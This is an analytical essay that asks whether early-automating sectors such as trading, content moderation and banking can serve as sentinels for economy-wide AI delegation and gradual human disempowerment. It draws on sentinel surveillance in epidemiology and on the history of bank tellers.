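# Early-automating sectors as sentinels for economy-wide AI delegation

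## The idea of a sentinel sector

An early-automating sector is a line of work in which machines took over a large share of the tasks or decisions well before they did in most other lines of work. Stock trading is a clear example. High-frequency trading, in which programs place orders at great speed without human intervention in individual trades, made up around 60% of share trading on European Union venues in 2018 and 2019, according to the *MiFID II consultation paper on algorithmic trading* from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. On India's National Stock Exchange, algorithms accounted for roughly 54% of cash share trades by value in early 2025, according to an editorial in Business Standard.

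Most of the economy is very different. In the U.S. Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey, 24.6% of American firms used AI in some business function between 21 September and 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart by the consultancy Kent Applied. Using AI also falls far short of letting it make decisions. The Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that, in a survey round from the previous winter, 66% of the firms that used AI used it only to augment tasks.

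In medicine and ecology, a sentinel is a small unit that observers deliberately choose to watch because they expect it to show a change before the whole population does. The same idea might apply to automation. Trading, translation, content moderation on large platforms and customer service could show early what happens when people hand most of the decisions in a field to machines. But a sector needs more than early automation to qualify as a sentinel, since the first sectors to automate may not be typical, and the sentinel literature gives conditions for choosing well.

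### Delegation, displacement, decision authority, diffusion

*Delegation* means letting an automated system make or carry out decisions that people used to make. Researchers differ on what it transfers. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to execute a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also includes responsibility and accountability, along with clear roles and boundaries. EU trading law sets a low threshold, counting trading as algorithmic once a program determines individual parameters of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. A fund manager who chooses a share but lets a program choose when to buy it has therefore delegated a small part of the decision. The definition excludes programs that only alert a trader to an opportunity, provided the trader then executes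 the order without an algorithm.

*Displacement* is the loss of human jobs, hours or pay because machines do the work. A call centre that lets software answer half its chats has delegated work. It displaces people if it then cuts the evening shift, but not if it keeps the shift and gives the staff harder queries. The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months, and Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, compares the answers. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% of firms reported an increase and 2.6% a decrease. Two years later the figures were 2.3% and 2.0%, although reported AI use had grown severalfold, partly because the Bureau broadened its question. Firms' answers about their own headcount leave out freelancers who stop getting commissions, which is a serious gap for a trade like translation. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*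 finds that firms using AI in more of their business functions were more likely to report job cuts, so breadth of use may be worth watching.

*Decision authority* is the power to decide what is done, including the power to refuse, reverse or change the machine's output. An editor who may reject a machine translation, and has time to read it, has this power. An editor who must approve four hundred pages an hour has the right to decide but little effect on the outcome. Economists describe this as the difference between formal and real authority. Worker displacement is a poor guide to who has decision authority, because a firm can keep its whole staff and follow the software on every question, or dismiss most of its staff while the few who remain set all the rules.

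*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology from its first users to other firms, sectors and countries. It can be abrupt. According to ESMA data, almost no bond trading on EU venues was algorithmic until about mid-2019, but algorithms accounted for around 80% of it in the third quarter of that year. Derivatives lagged, with about 70% of trades still non-algorithmic at the end of 2019.

Most statements about how automated a sector is rest on its *volume share*, the fraction of all items that machines handle. In the six months before August 2026, for example, online platforms reported about 3.7 billion moderation decisions to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, and 42% of them were fully automated. That percentage gives the removal of a spam link the same weight as the suspension of a politician's account. Volume share also depends on what counts as an item. Most derivatives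 trades in the EU in late 2019 were non-algorithmic, yet firms engaged in algorithmic trading entered most of the orders, because market makers constantly post quotes that never lead to a trade. For the economy as a whole, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from the end of 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, about 41% of the workforce used generative AI for work, and about 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. These figures are compatible because they have different denominators, and anyone comparing an early sector with "the economy" has to choose one.

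### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) hypothesizes that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and states step by step as AI replaces their participation, even if no AI system seizes power or violates its own specification. This possibility is much of the reason for wanting an early warning.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that large social systems serve people fairly well for two kinds of reason. People steer these systems explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy. They also steer them implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human work and judgement, and this is probably more important. A company needs workers, whose wages also make them customers. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. This dependence is easy to overlook because,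 as the paper puts it, "we have never seen its absence".

If machines replace people at work, most income no longer goes to workers, and households lose spending power and the leverage they had because their work was needed. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens educated or content. The paper's closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which gets its income from oil or similar sources and depends less on its population. Where a system already rewards something harmful to people, AI may also pursue that reward more effectively than people did.

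The systems then affect one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to lobby for rules that favour further replacement. Helping people in one system can also weaken them in another. If the state supports everyone whom AI has put out of work, they come to depend on it economically just as they lose their own economic leverage over it. By the end, people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, and Kulveit and colleagues think this could become irreversible.

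Competition drives the process because a firm that insists on strict human oversight may lose to one that cedes control to faster systems. People may also stop training for work they expect machines to take, which makes the expectation come true sooner. People need not suffer hardship at first. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, they grow richer in absolute terms while their share of economic influence shrinks, so output and income figures would look healthy throughout.

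Kulveit and colleagues therefore ask for other measures. For the economy, they want to track the AI share of GDP (counted separately from labour and capital), the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. For culture, they propose measuring how much widely consumed content comes from AI. They also call for early-warning indicators of feedback loops between these domains and for historical study of similar dynamics in past technological transitions. Two of their open questions bear directly on sentinels: how to tell helpful augmentation from a harmful loss of influence, and beyond what thresholds influence is critically compromised.

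Existing instruments measure things related to AI delegation, but not delegation itself. Brookings' *Counting AI* sets out a plan for adding data on AI investment and use to US national statistics, which would be needed to calculate AI's share of GDP. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve indicators, including productivity growth, interest rates and electricity generation, but none that counts decisions. As of July 2026 it found no decisive evidence of transformation, though it rated the rise in capital's share of income as strong evidence. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer to measuring delegation. It surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives, who used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. That makes wholesale delegation of corporate strategy unlikely at the time of the survey, but hours of use do not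 show whether the executive's judgement or the AI's prevailed.

Other researchers have looked at individual people or events. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses conversations with AI assistants and finds users who appear to follow AI-written scripts for personal decisions word for word. In the *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, one of Kulveit's co-authors collects warning signs as they turn up, such as Albania's appointment of an AI system as a government minister. It is hard to tell from such a list how many uneventful cases there are for each striking one.

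Unlike these sources, early-automating sectors have years of records that separate machine activity from human activity, in some cases because the law requires it. *Gradual Disempowerment* briefly mentions product recommendation, trading and logistics as areas where people have already delegated a small number of choices to algorithms, and adds that individual humans still guide most economic activity. It later suggests that financial markets might one day move too quickly for people to take part, which researchers can already examine in trading.

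### Two inferences

A sector can warn of a wider loss of control only if it supports two inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is about whether and when other sectors will follow. The second is about whether a high machine share means that people no longer decide.

The best evidence that changes in an early sector predict changes in others would be a repeated sequence, in which other sectors move in the same direction after an interval steady enough to have been used for forecasting. The sequence would recur across countries, with the same cause, such as competitive pressure, visible each time. It would count against the inference if the other sectors stalled, if one new technology reached all of them at once and so left no lead time, or if the order in which they automated were unstable. There is already some sign of an unstable order. In the EU, trading in shares was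 much more automated than trading in derivatives in 2019. In India, people traded most of the value in cash shares until 2023–24, by which time machines had dominated derivatives for most of a decade.

It also matters why a sector automated early. If the reason was a property that other work lacks, the sector's history is weak evidence about that work. Tomašev and colleagues list properties that affect how safely a task can be delegated, including how easy the result is to verify, whether the effects can be undone, and how subjective success is. The properties that matter may not be the obvious ones, however. Trading automated early, even though Tomašev and colleagues give executing a financial trade as an example of an irreversible action that calls for stricter safeguards.

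Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to this style of extrapolation. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues allow only for feedback that reinforces the trend, and that they depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects mobilisation and counter-mobilisation, and different speeds of diffusion under different regimes, so trajectories may branch or reverse. He has good historical grounds for this, but the possibility of such responses makes a sentinel hard to test. If there was a warning from trading or translation and the rest of the economy did not follow, the sector may have been a bad sentinel, or people may have heeded the warning. Telling these apart would require evidence of what people did in between.

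A sector's lead time over the wider economy is also hard to measure because the main American survey question on AI use keeps changing. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions", and measured adoption jumped from about 10% to about 18%. In October 2026, following an executive order, it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

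Whether machines control a sector is harder to test than how much of its activity they carry out, because control is mostly unrecorded. Programs can place 60% of a market's trades within limits that people set that morning and will change the next day. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that humans routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to alter the objectives, the rules and the authority itself. Dependence on machines therefore does not necessarily produce disempowerment, which would be permanent only if people lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it.

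Evidence that a high share means lost control would therefore come from attempts to intervene. It would include reviewers who almost never overrule the machine even when it is wrong, or who lack the time and information to try. It would also include systems that nobody could switch off without unacceptable losses, and firms that kept human review and lost their business to firms that dropped it. Evidence that people keep control would be cases where they change an objective, halt a system or reverse its decisions, and the change takes effect. A rule that allows them to do this is weak evidence until somebody uses it.

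A low share of decisions made by machines isn't reassuring either, because AI can influence the decisions people make. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who still make every decision but ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. A count of automated decisions in that legislature would be zero. The EU's definition of algorithmic trading similarly leaves out programs that only advise.

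The two inferences can fail independently. Automation might spread from the early sectors to the rest of the economy while people stay in charge, in which case the early sectors would have been a sign of changes in working life but not of a loss of control. Or people might have lost control of some markets for reasons specific to those markets. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis requires both inferences to hold and losses of control in different sectors to reinforce one another. Records from a single sector cannot settle whether the losses reinforce one another, because that depends on links between sectors.

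## How sentinel surveillance works in medicine and ecology

Health agencies and ecologists rely on sentinels, such as a few clinics or one bird species, when monitoring a whole population would cost too much or take too long. They have done this for more than a century and have made some large mistakes.

### Canaries, clinics and crows

In 1895 the physiologist John Scott Haldane proposed taking a small warm-blooded animal into mines to detect carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas that people cannot smell. By 1896 miners were using canaries. A canary breathes the same air as the miners but much faster for its size, so the gas overcomes it first. When the bird swayed or fell off its perch, the miners got out. They needed no statistical model to infer their own danger from the bird's condition, because the gas harms both in the same way, and a false alarm meant only some lost work.

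Sentinel clinics for influenza have a different advantage, which is that they see cases early. In the United States, a network called ILINet measures the percentage of doctor visits that are for influenza-like illness. The patients are no more susceptible than their neighbours, but they see a doctor before severe cases fill the hospitals and well before anyone has counted the deaths. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, describe the aim of such surveillance as determining the timing, location and magnitude of outbreaks. Hospitals can then add staff, and health departments can urge people to get vaccinated.

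West Nile virus, which mosquitoes carry between birds and people, caused its first outbreak in the Western Hemisphere in 1999. In and around New York City, 62 people fell ill and seven died. *Crow deaths as a sentinel surveillance system for West Nile virus* (Eidson, Komar and colleagues, 2001) reports that laboratories confirmed the virus in 295 dead birds that year, 89% of them American crows. The dead birds helped to identify the cause of the human outbreak, but nobody found an infected bird that had died before the first people fell ill, so it was still unknown whether crows could give an early warning.

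*Dead bird surveillance as an early warning system for West Nile virus* (Eidson, Kramer and colleagues, 2001) reports how New York State tested this in 2000. Local health departments logged 71,332 ill or dead birds. Laboratories tested 3,976 of them and found the virus in 1,263. In 60 of the state's 62 counties, a dead bird provided the first confirmation that the virus was present. The first person fell ill on 20 July. Collectors had picked up two infected crows 59 days earlier, on 22 May, but the laboratory result came only on 9 June, which reduced the usable warning to 41 days. Another infected crow, found on Long Island on 1 April, gave no warning because it stayed in a freezer until August. Counts of dead crows, which needed no laboratory, rose steeply in early July.

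Eidson, Schmit and colleagues (2005) explain in *Dead Crow Density and West Nile Virus Monitoring, New York* that crows react early to West Nile virus because it kills so many of them, and that people notice because crows are large, common and easy to recognise. According to the review *Dogs (Canis familiaris) as Sentinels for Human Infectious Disease*, an ideal animal sentinel would survive the infection and not help to spread it, but crows usually die of West Nile virus and carry enough of it in their blood to infect mosquitoes.

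A city can use clusters of dead crows to decide where to treat mosquito larvae, trap mosquitoes for testing and warn residents. *Dead Bird Clusters as an Early Warning System for West Nile Virus* (Mostashari, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2003) adapted a statistical method to find such clusters in New York City as reports came in. *Dead Crow Reports and Location of Human West Nile Virus Cases, Chicago* (Watson, Jones and colleagues, 2004) found that in 2002, rates of human illness were three times higher inside the areas with many early crow deaths than outside them. That analysis was retrospective, so it supports the link between crow deaths and human illness but doesn't show that anyone could have acted on it in time.

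The link also varies from place to place. *A GIS-driven integrated real-time surveillance pilot system for national West Nile virus* cites studies in which 90.5% of dead crows tested positive in Illinois but only 47% in New York State, so a dead crow was stronger evidence of the virus in Illinois. The number of dead crows reported also depends on how many people live nearby and whether news coverage has prompted them to look. If the surviving crows become immune, deaths will fall even where the virus is still circulating.

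### HIV estimates and the revisions of 2007

Detecting that a virus has arrived is easier than estimating how many people have it. From the mid-1980s, health ministries tracked HIV by testing pregnant women at selected public antenatal clinics. These women were sexually active and easy to reach, and in countries where HIV had spread through the general population, researchers considered them a good approximation of all adults. India began this testing in 1998. *Q + A on India's revised AIDS estimates*, from the United Nations programme on HIV/AIDS (UNAIDS), says that for a month or two each year, each selected clinic tested everyone who came in.

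Indian officials estimated a national total from clinic data by adding three numbers. For the first, they applied the infection rate at antenatal clinics, mostly in large public hospitals, to the whole adult population. For the second, they applied the much higher rate at clinics for sexually transmitted infections to the 5–6% of adults they assumed caught such an infection each year. The third came from estimates for high-risk groups such as sex workers.

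*A population-based study of human immunodeficiency virus in south India* (Dandona, Lakshmi and colleagues, 2006) checked this method in Guntur, a district with one of the highest estimated infection rates in its state. The researchers drew a random sample of 13,838 adults, and 91% gave blood. After adjusting for groups the survey had missed, they estimated that 45,942 adults had HIV. The official method gave 112,635, about 2.5 times as many.

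They could account for nearly all of the gap. Including the figure from clinics for sexually transmitted infections added 32,008 people, although the antenatal figure was already too high without it. Private doctors tended to send women with known or suspected HIV to public hospitals, which added about 21,000. Poorer women, who had higher infection rates, also used those hospitals more, which added almost 13,000. Among all women in the survey who had recently been pregnant, 1.67% had HIV, almost exactly the rate for adults in general, so pregnant women were a good sentinel group, but those who went to the big public hospitals were unrepresentative.

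A national household survey in 2005–06 then tested more than 100,000 people across India. The official estimate for 2005 had been 5.7 million people with HIV (range 3.4 to 9.4 million). *Patterns and Distribution of HIV among Adult Men and Women in India* reports a new estimate of 2.5 million for 2006 (range 2.0 to 3.1 million). Even the low end of the old range was above the top of the new one. India also expanded its sentinel surveillance from 155 sites in 1998 to more than 1,100 in 2006. The added sites helped, but *Patterns and Distribution* attributes the reduction largely to the survey.

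India was the largest single reason for a worldwide correction to HIV estimates. UNAIDS's *AIDS epidemic update* (2007) put the number of people living with HIV at 33.2 million, down 16% from the 39.5 million published a year earlier. Six countries (Angola, India, Kenya, Mozambique, Nigeria and Zimbabwe) accounted for 70% of the difference. Most of the reduction came from better methods. The new methods gave 32.7 million for 2006, according to WHO's *Global HIV prevalence has levelled off*, so the estimate rose slightly over the year, even though the published totals fell by more than six million.

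In *Comparison of adult HIV prevalence from national population-based surveys and antenatal clinic surveillance*, Gouws, Mishra and Fowler (2008) compared the two sources in 26 countries. Survey rates were typically about 0.8 times the clinic rates, so they recommended multiplying clinic rates by 0.8 in countries that had no survey. But the ratio varied widely: it was 0.45 in urban Haiti and 1.43 in urban Chad. A country that multiplied its clinic rate by 0.8 could therefore be wrong by a factor of nearly two in either direction.

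The reason for the gap also differed. In *Comparison of HIV prevalence estimates from antenatal care surveillance and population-based surveys*, Montana, Mishra and Hong (2008) found that survey respondents in five African countries who lived within 15 km of a sentinel clinic had infection rates similar to the clinic's. The gap arose because the areas around the clinics, which the clinics represented fairly well, were not representative of the country as a whole. Ghys, Walker and colleagues (2008) explain in *Improved data, methods and tools for the 2007 HIV and AIDS estimates* that urban sites were mostly in the larger towns and that rural sites left out remote areas. In Guntur, by contrast, the gap came from who went to the hospital.

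The clinics remained useful for tracking change because they reported every year or two, and household surveys were too expensive to repeat that often. India's analysts estimated the level of HIV in 2006 mainly from the survey and took the trend since 2001 from antenatal clinics that had reported consistently. Adding or dropping clinics can distort the trend. In Lesotho, HIV among young pregnant women appeared to fall from about 25% in 2003 to 21% in 2005, but UNAIDS warned that new clinics in the sample might explain the drop.

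Household surveys also have errors, since they miss people in prisons, barracks and brothels. In the most extreme case that Ghys and colleagues cite, including such people would raise India's adult HIV rate from 0.28% to 0.35%. That increase is small compared with the survey's correction to the clinic-based estimate, which had been 0.9%. Calibrations also go out of date. Treatment keeps people with HIV alive longer, so the proportion infected can rise while new infections fall.

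### The dispute over indicator species

Ecologists use an "indicator species" as a stand-in for things "too difficult, inconvenient, or expensive to measure", as Landres, Verner and Thomas put it in *Ecological Uses of Vertebrate Indicator Species* (1988). They accept some of these uses, such as taking the absence of certain lichens as a sign of sulphur dioxide in the air, or a distressed canary as a sign of bad air in a mine. In both cases the pollutant acts on the organism directly. They advise caution even here, because metals can build up in an animal through its food, so the level in the animal may not match the level in its surroundings.

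Landres and his co-authors object to using one vertebrate species to track the numbers or habitat of others, which US regulations required the Forest Service to do. One proposal was to manage 414 species of forest vertebrates by managing for elk and three kinds of hawk. The usual justification was that species in the same guild, which use the same kind of resource, would respond alike. But when researchers compared 19 bird species from five guilds in managed and undisturbed old-growth forest in north-eastern Oregon, numbers changed in parallel in only one guild, which had just two species. Landres and his co-authors explain that habitat may limit one species while predators, disease or weather on a migration route limit another. They would use indicators only where no other method is available, with explicit selection criteria and outside review.

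Measuring the species of interest directly avoids the problem but covers only the few that someone has chosen to measure. Anyone using an indicator has to establish for which species, places and periods the relationship holds, and what causes it. Few studies have done both. In *An Empirical Assessment and Comparison of Species-Based and Habitat-Based Surrogates*, Lindenmayer, Likens and colleagues used 30 years of forest records to compare animals with habitat features, such as large old trees, as stand-ins for other wildlife. They warn that weak stand-ins can leave managers unable to tell whether their interventions worked.

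Defenders reply that nobody can afford to monitor whole communities of species, and *Informing indicator species selection by combining species associations and environmental responses* repeats this point. *Two roles for ecological surrogacy* attributes part of the dispute to confusion between two purposes. Some species provide information about an ecosystem, while protecting others, such as an animal whose large territory shelters many neighbours, helps to achieve a management goal. A species may suit one purpose and be useless for the other. *Using ecological niche theory to avoid uninformative biodiversity surrogates* proposes rejecting candidates in advance if no mechanism connects them to the target or if they respond on the wrong timescale. This concedes much of the criticism. Both sides want a causal reason to expect an indicator to work, and the Oregon birds show why a plausible reason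 still needs testing.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends chose its indicators without a causal reason to expect that they would track flu. According to *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance tools, in 2008 Google tested 50 million common search queries against official figures for influenza-like illness and combined the 45 that matched best into a linear model. Its accuracy was first reported as 97%. Its main attraction was that its estimates appeared one to two weeks before ILINet's.

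Google Flu Trends missed the first American wave of the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. Google updated the model that September with early pandemic data. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) compared both versions with ILINet and found that the updated model did better in the second wave. In the 2012–13 season, however, Flu Trends greatly overestimated the amount of illness and put the peak three weeks late (*Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*). Google recalibrated it again, then stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

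The usual explanation for the overestimates is that news about influenza led healthy people to search for it, and that the model could not distinguish influenza from illnesses with similar symptoms. Some of the 45 queries also probably matched past data by coincidence, because Google chose them from 50 million by how well they fit that data. ILINet was slower, but Google needed it to find out that the model was wrong. Both recalibrations came after a failure, too late to protect users from it.

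### What an alarm is worth

Even a sentinel with a sound causal basis gives false alarms, and the more it gives, the less an alarm should change anyone's mind. Suppose an infection has a 20% chance of spreading widely in a given year. The sentinel gives an alarm in 80% of the years when the infection spreads widely (its sensitivity) and no alarm in 60% of the years when it doesn't (its specificity).

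In 100 such years, the infection spreads in 20, and the sentinel gives an alarm in 16 of them. In the other 80 years it gives 32 false alarms. Only 16 of the 48 alarms are right:

0.80 × 0.20 / (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.80) = 0.16 / 0.48 = 1/3

An alarm therefore raises the chance of wide spread from 20% to about 33%. Silence is somewhat more informative. Wide spread occurs in four of the 52 years without an alarm, so a quiet year lowers the chance to about 8%.

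| Specificity | False alarms in 100 years | Chance of wide spread after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32 | 33% |
| 80% | 16 | 50% |
| 90% | 8 | 67% |
| 95% | 4 | 80% |

Perfect sensitivity would help much less. If the sentinel detected every real spread but its specificity stayed at 60%, 20 out of 52 alarms would be correct, or 38%. Most of the errors come from years without wide spread, because those years are four times as common as years with it.

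An alarm's reliability also depends on how common the problem is. Early alarms are the most useful but also the hardest to trust, because the problem is still rare. In the New York study, pathologists examined birds for visible signs of West Nile virus, such as an enlarged spleen, before the laboratory test. Before the first human case, specificity was 90%, but only 28% of the suspicious-looking birds had the virus, because only 9% of all the birds tested were infected. Later in the season, specificity fell to 62%, yet 55% of suspicious-looking birds had the virus, because 41% of those tested were infected. At the earlier infection rate, only about 14% of the birds that looked suspicious in the later examinations would have had the virus.

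How strong an alarm must be depends on the response it would prompt. A one-in-three chance may justify telling residents to use insect repellent and testing more mosquitoes, but spraying a whole city is harder to justify. In New York, Eidson and colleagues recommended testing every kind of dead bird until a laboratory had confirmed the virus in an area, then testing only the birds most likely to test positive, to save money.

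### Conditions for a good sentinel

The following checklist applies to clinics and crows, and could equally apply to an early-automating sector:

1. Same exposure: the cause that affects the sentinel also reaches the wider population, by a similar route.
2. Greater sensitivity: the sentinel responds to a smaller dose than the population does, or responds more visibly.
3. Shorter delay: the result reaches somebody who can act before the population changes, after allowing for collection, testing and reporting.
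4. Known mapping: observers have measured how the sentinel's readings relate to the population in the place where they use them, including the rate of false alarms.
5. Regular calibration: a representative sample checks the readings on a fixed schedule, and any trend comes from the same sites throughout.

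## Bank tellers, telephone operators and radiologists: forecasts from early automation

One way to learn how far early automation can be trusted as a warning is to compare what people expected with what happened in occupations that machines entered long ago. Good records exist for bank tellers, telephone operators and radiologists, but these mainly concern displacement and provide less evidence about decision authority.

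### Cash machines and bank branches

American banks began installing automated teller machines in the 1970s. The machines dispensed cash and took deposits, two of a teller's most common tasks. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, puts the cost of a transaction at 27 cents by machine and $1.07 by teller. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of machines in the United States rose from 60,000 to 352,000. The number of tellers also rose, from 500,000 to 527,000, according to figures that Econlife (2015) took from a chart by the economist James Bessen.

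Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, explains why teller jobs survived the cash machine. Branches with cash machines needed fewer staff and were cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers could open more of them. Between 1988 and 2004, the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13, but the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time getting to know customers and selling them loans and other services, which made the remaining tellers more valuable to the bank.

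The number of tellers is the number of branches multiplied by the tellers in each, so Bessen's figures imply a ratio of 2004 tellers to 1988 tellers:

1.43 × 13/20 = 0.93

On these figures, urban branches employed about 7% fewer tellers in total in 2004 than in 1988. New branches made up for most of the lost jobs, but banks would have needed 54% more branches than in 1988 to make up for all of them.

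The well-known fall in tellers per urban bank branch, from about 20 to a little over 13, may be a fall in total branch staff. Hannan and Hanweck (2008), in *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches*, report the same fall over the same years, but for all employees of an urban branch. Their figures are also rough, because they estimated them from census counts of bank offices in broad size bands.

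Bessen sees the tellers as an example of a general pattern. In the nineteenth century, power looms removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weavers grew, because cloth became cheaper and people bought far more of it. Economists call demand elastic when a fall in price brings a more than proportional rise in the quantity people buy. Automating part of a job can increase the number of people doing it if demand is elastic enough, but reduces that number if it isn't.

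### Did deregulation do the work?

Banks might have opened the new branches even without cash machines. Many American states used to limit where a bank could open branches, and they lifted those limits during the decades when the machines spread.

Hannan and Hanweck tested this with data on more than 2,000 local markets from 1988 to 2004. They followed each market over time and controlled for changes that affected all markets in the same year. Urban markets had about 10% more branches, and rural markets about 5% more, when banks were free to open branches anywhere in the state. The number of branches also rose where population and incomes grew, where banks earned more on the money they took in, and where traffic got worse, presumably because people in congested cities want a bank nearby.

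The 10% figure and Bessen's 43% are based on different sets of branches. Bessen counted the branches of commercial banks, many of which replaced branches of savings associations, a separate kind of lender that was shrinking. Hannan and Hanweck measured the effect of deregulation on the branches of both kinds of lender together. Between 1988 and 2006, commercial bank branches rose by 39%, but the combined total rose by only 12%. For a state that lifted its limits in those years, deregulation could therefore have mattered as much as everything else combined.

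The 12% also makes the growth in branches less impressive. Between 1988 and 2005 the American population grew by 21% and real disposable income by nearly 66%, so the country had fewer branches per person in 2005 than in 1988. Cash machines may have made small branches viable, but a growing and richer population gave banks much of their reason to open them. Nobody has isolated the machines' contribution in these data. The machines spread nationwide, so a method that removes nationwide changes also removes most of their effect. Markets with faster branch growth did see larger falls in staff per branch, as Bessen's mechanism implies, though Hannan and Hanweck avoid saying which caused which.

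### Misled twice

Oks recalls that Barack Obama used to blame cash machines for lost teller jobs, while J. D. Vance, as vice president, cited tellers as proof that technology mostly makes workers more productive. Economists and official forecasters made both mistakes too, about fifteen years apart.

Employment in American banking peaked at 1.5 million in 1989 and had fallen by more than 6% by 1996, although banks' assets kept growing. Craig (1997), in *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?*, attributed the decline to machines. Cash machine transactions had risen from 3.5 billion in 1985 to 10 billion in 1995, and some analysts expected banks to cut another 20% of jobs by the end of the following decade. Morisi (1996), in the *Monthly Labor Review*, more cautiously named bank failures and mergers as causes and said cash machines may have contributed.

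When Radecki (1997) wrote *Potential Employment Effects of the Restructuring of Retail Banking*, banks were replacing traditional branches, which had about twelve staff, with supermarket counters, which had about six, and moving customers' enquiries to telephone centres. Radecki estimated that employment in retail banking could fall by half if every commercial bank in New York State halved its number of branches and split the remainder evenly between the two types.

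American commercial banks had 27% more offices in 2006 than in 1994. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen (2016) connects the teller job losses of the 1990s with the savings and loan crisis, a wave of failures among lenders, and reports that teller employment, measured in full-time equivalents, had grown by 2.0% a year since 2000. An observer in 1997 could have seen employment falling and machine use rising fast, and had a plausible causal explanation linking the two, but would still have been wrong about the next decade.

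Then the opposite conclusion took hold. Bessen wrote that the cash machine "may be more a representative example than an exception". In March 2012 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational profile *Tellers* projected that the number of tellers would rise by 1% between 2010 and 2020. As late as 2019, Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* used tellers as an example of a job that had survived the arrival of a successful machine.

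| Year | Tellers in the United States | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 500,000 | Econlife |
| 2002 | 527,000 | Econlife |
| 2010 | 560,000 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2020, as projected in 2012 | 567,300 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2025 | 339,200 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2035, as projected in 2026 | 294,500 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

The United States had 39% fewer bank tellers in 2025 than in 2010. The number of full-time tellers fell faster, from 332,000 in 2010 to 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022, according to Oks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects teller employment to fall a further 13% by 2035, while total employment grows by 3%.

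The decline in teller jobs did not show up in tellers' pay. The median teller's pay rose from 71% of the median for all workers in 2010 to 84% in 2025. The remaining work may have been more skilled, or banks may have cut their worst-paid posts first.

### What the smartphone did

Oks argues that the smartphone displaced bank tellers, which the cash machine had not done. The cash machine took over tasks inside the branch, but customers still came in, so the bank still had a use for people who could talk to them. Banking apps gave customers a reason not to come at all. As visits fell, turning tellers into salespeople made less sense because they had fewer customers to sell to. The bank could then close the branch, which eliminated even the tasks there that no machine could do. Oks concludes that workers lose their jobs through "paradigm replacement, not task automation". A machine that fits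 into the existing way of working leaves some tasks that still need a person, whereas a new way of working may not need that person at all.

Teller employment began to decline long after cash machines had saturated the market. Banks employed about as many tellers in 2010 as in 2007, so the financial crisis is not an obvious cause. The number of commercial bank branches peaked at 82,965 in 2012 (Colson 2024, *Super ATMs*). Bank of America closed about 40% of its branches between 2008 and 2025.

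Comparisons between places are better evidence than timing. In *The Decline of Bank Branching*, Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan studied American branch openings and closings from 2001 to 2023. They found that closures were more common where customers were financially sophisticated, used digital banking more and moved their money when interest rates changed. The Richmond Fed (2025) reports that banks have recently closed about 5% of branches a year in the areas with the most rate-sensitive customers and less than 2% in the areas with the least sensitive. This supports Oks, but customers who chase better rates are also less profitable, which gives banks a second reason to leave. The data do not cleanly separate the effect of mobile banking from the effect of having less profitable customers.

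Oks's general lesson is probably too strong even for tellers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects fewer tellers in each remaining branch because of video kiosks and improved cash machines that can issue debit cards or detect counterfeit notes. This is the same kind of task automation that did little harm to total teller employment in 1995, when the number of branches was growing. In 2026, with the number of branches falling, it can add to job losses.

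Bessen's definitions also excluded this threat. He does not count self-service as automation, because it moves work to the customer without necessarily reducing it. His example is the airport kiosk that replaced the ticket agent, and depositing a cheque by phone is a similar change. He acknowledged that such changes can eliminate particular jobs, but argued that they need not cause major losses across the economy as a whole.

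Almost everyone in this debate counted tellers. Craig noted in passing that banks had begun to replace loan officers' judgement with formulas, which were generally better at avoiding bad loans. Teller counts would not have shown this shift in decision authority.

### Telephone operators

Early telephone operators connected each call by hand at a switchboard. The job was among the most common for American women in the early 1900s, and operators once made up more than half of the workforce at AT&T, which ran most of the network. Inventors produced a mechanical switch in the 1880s that could connect calls without operators, but AT&T started replacing operators with such switches only in the late 1910s and took decades more to finish.

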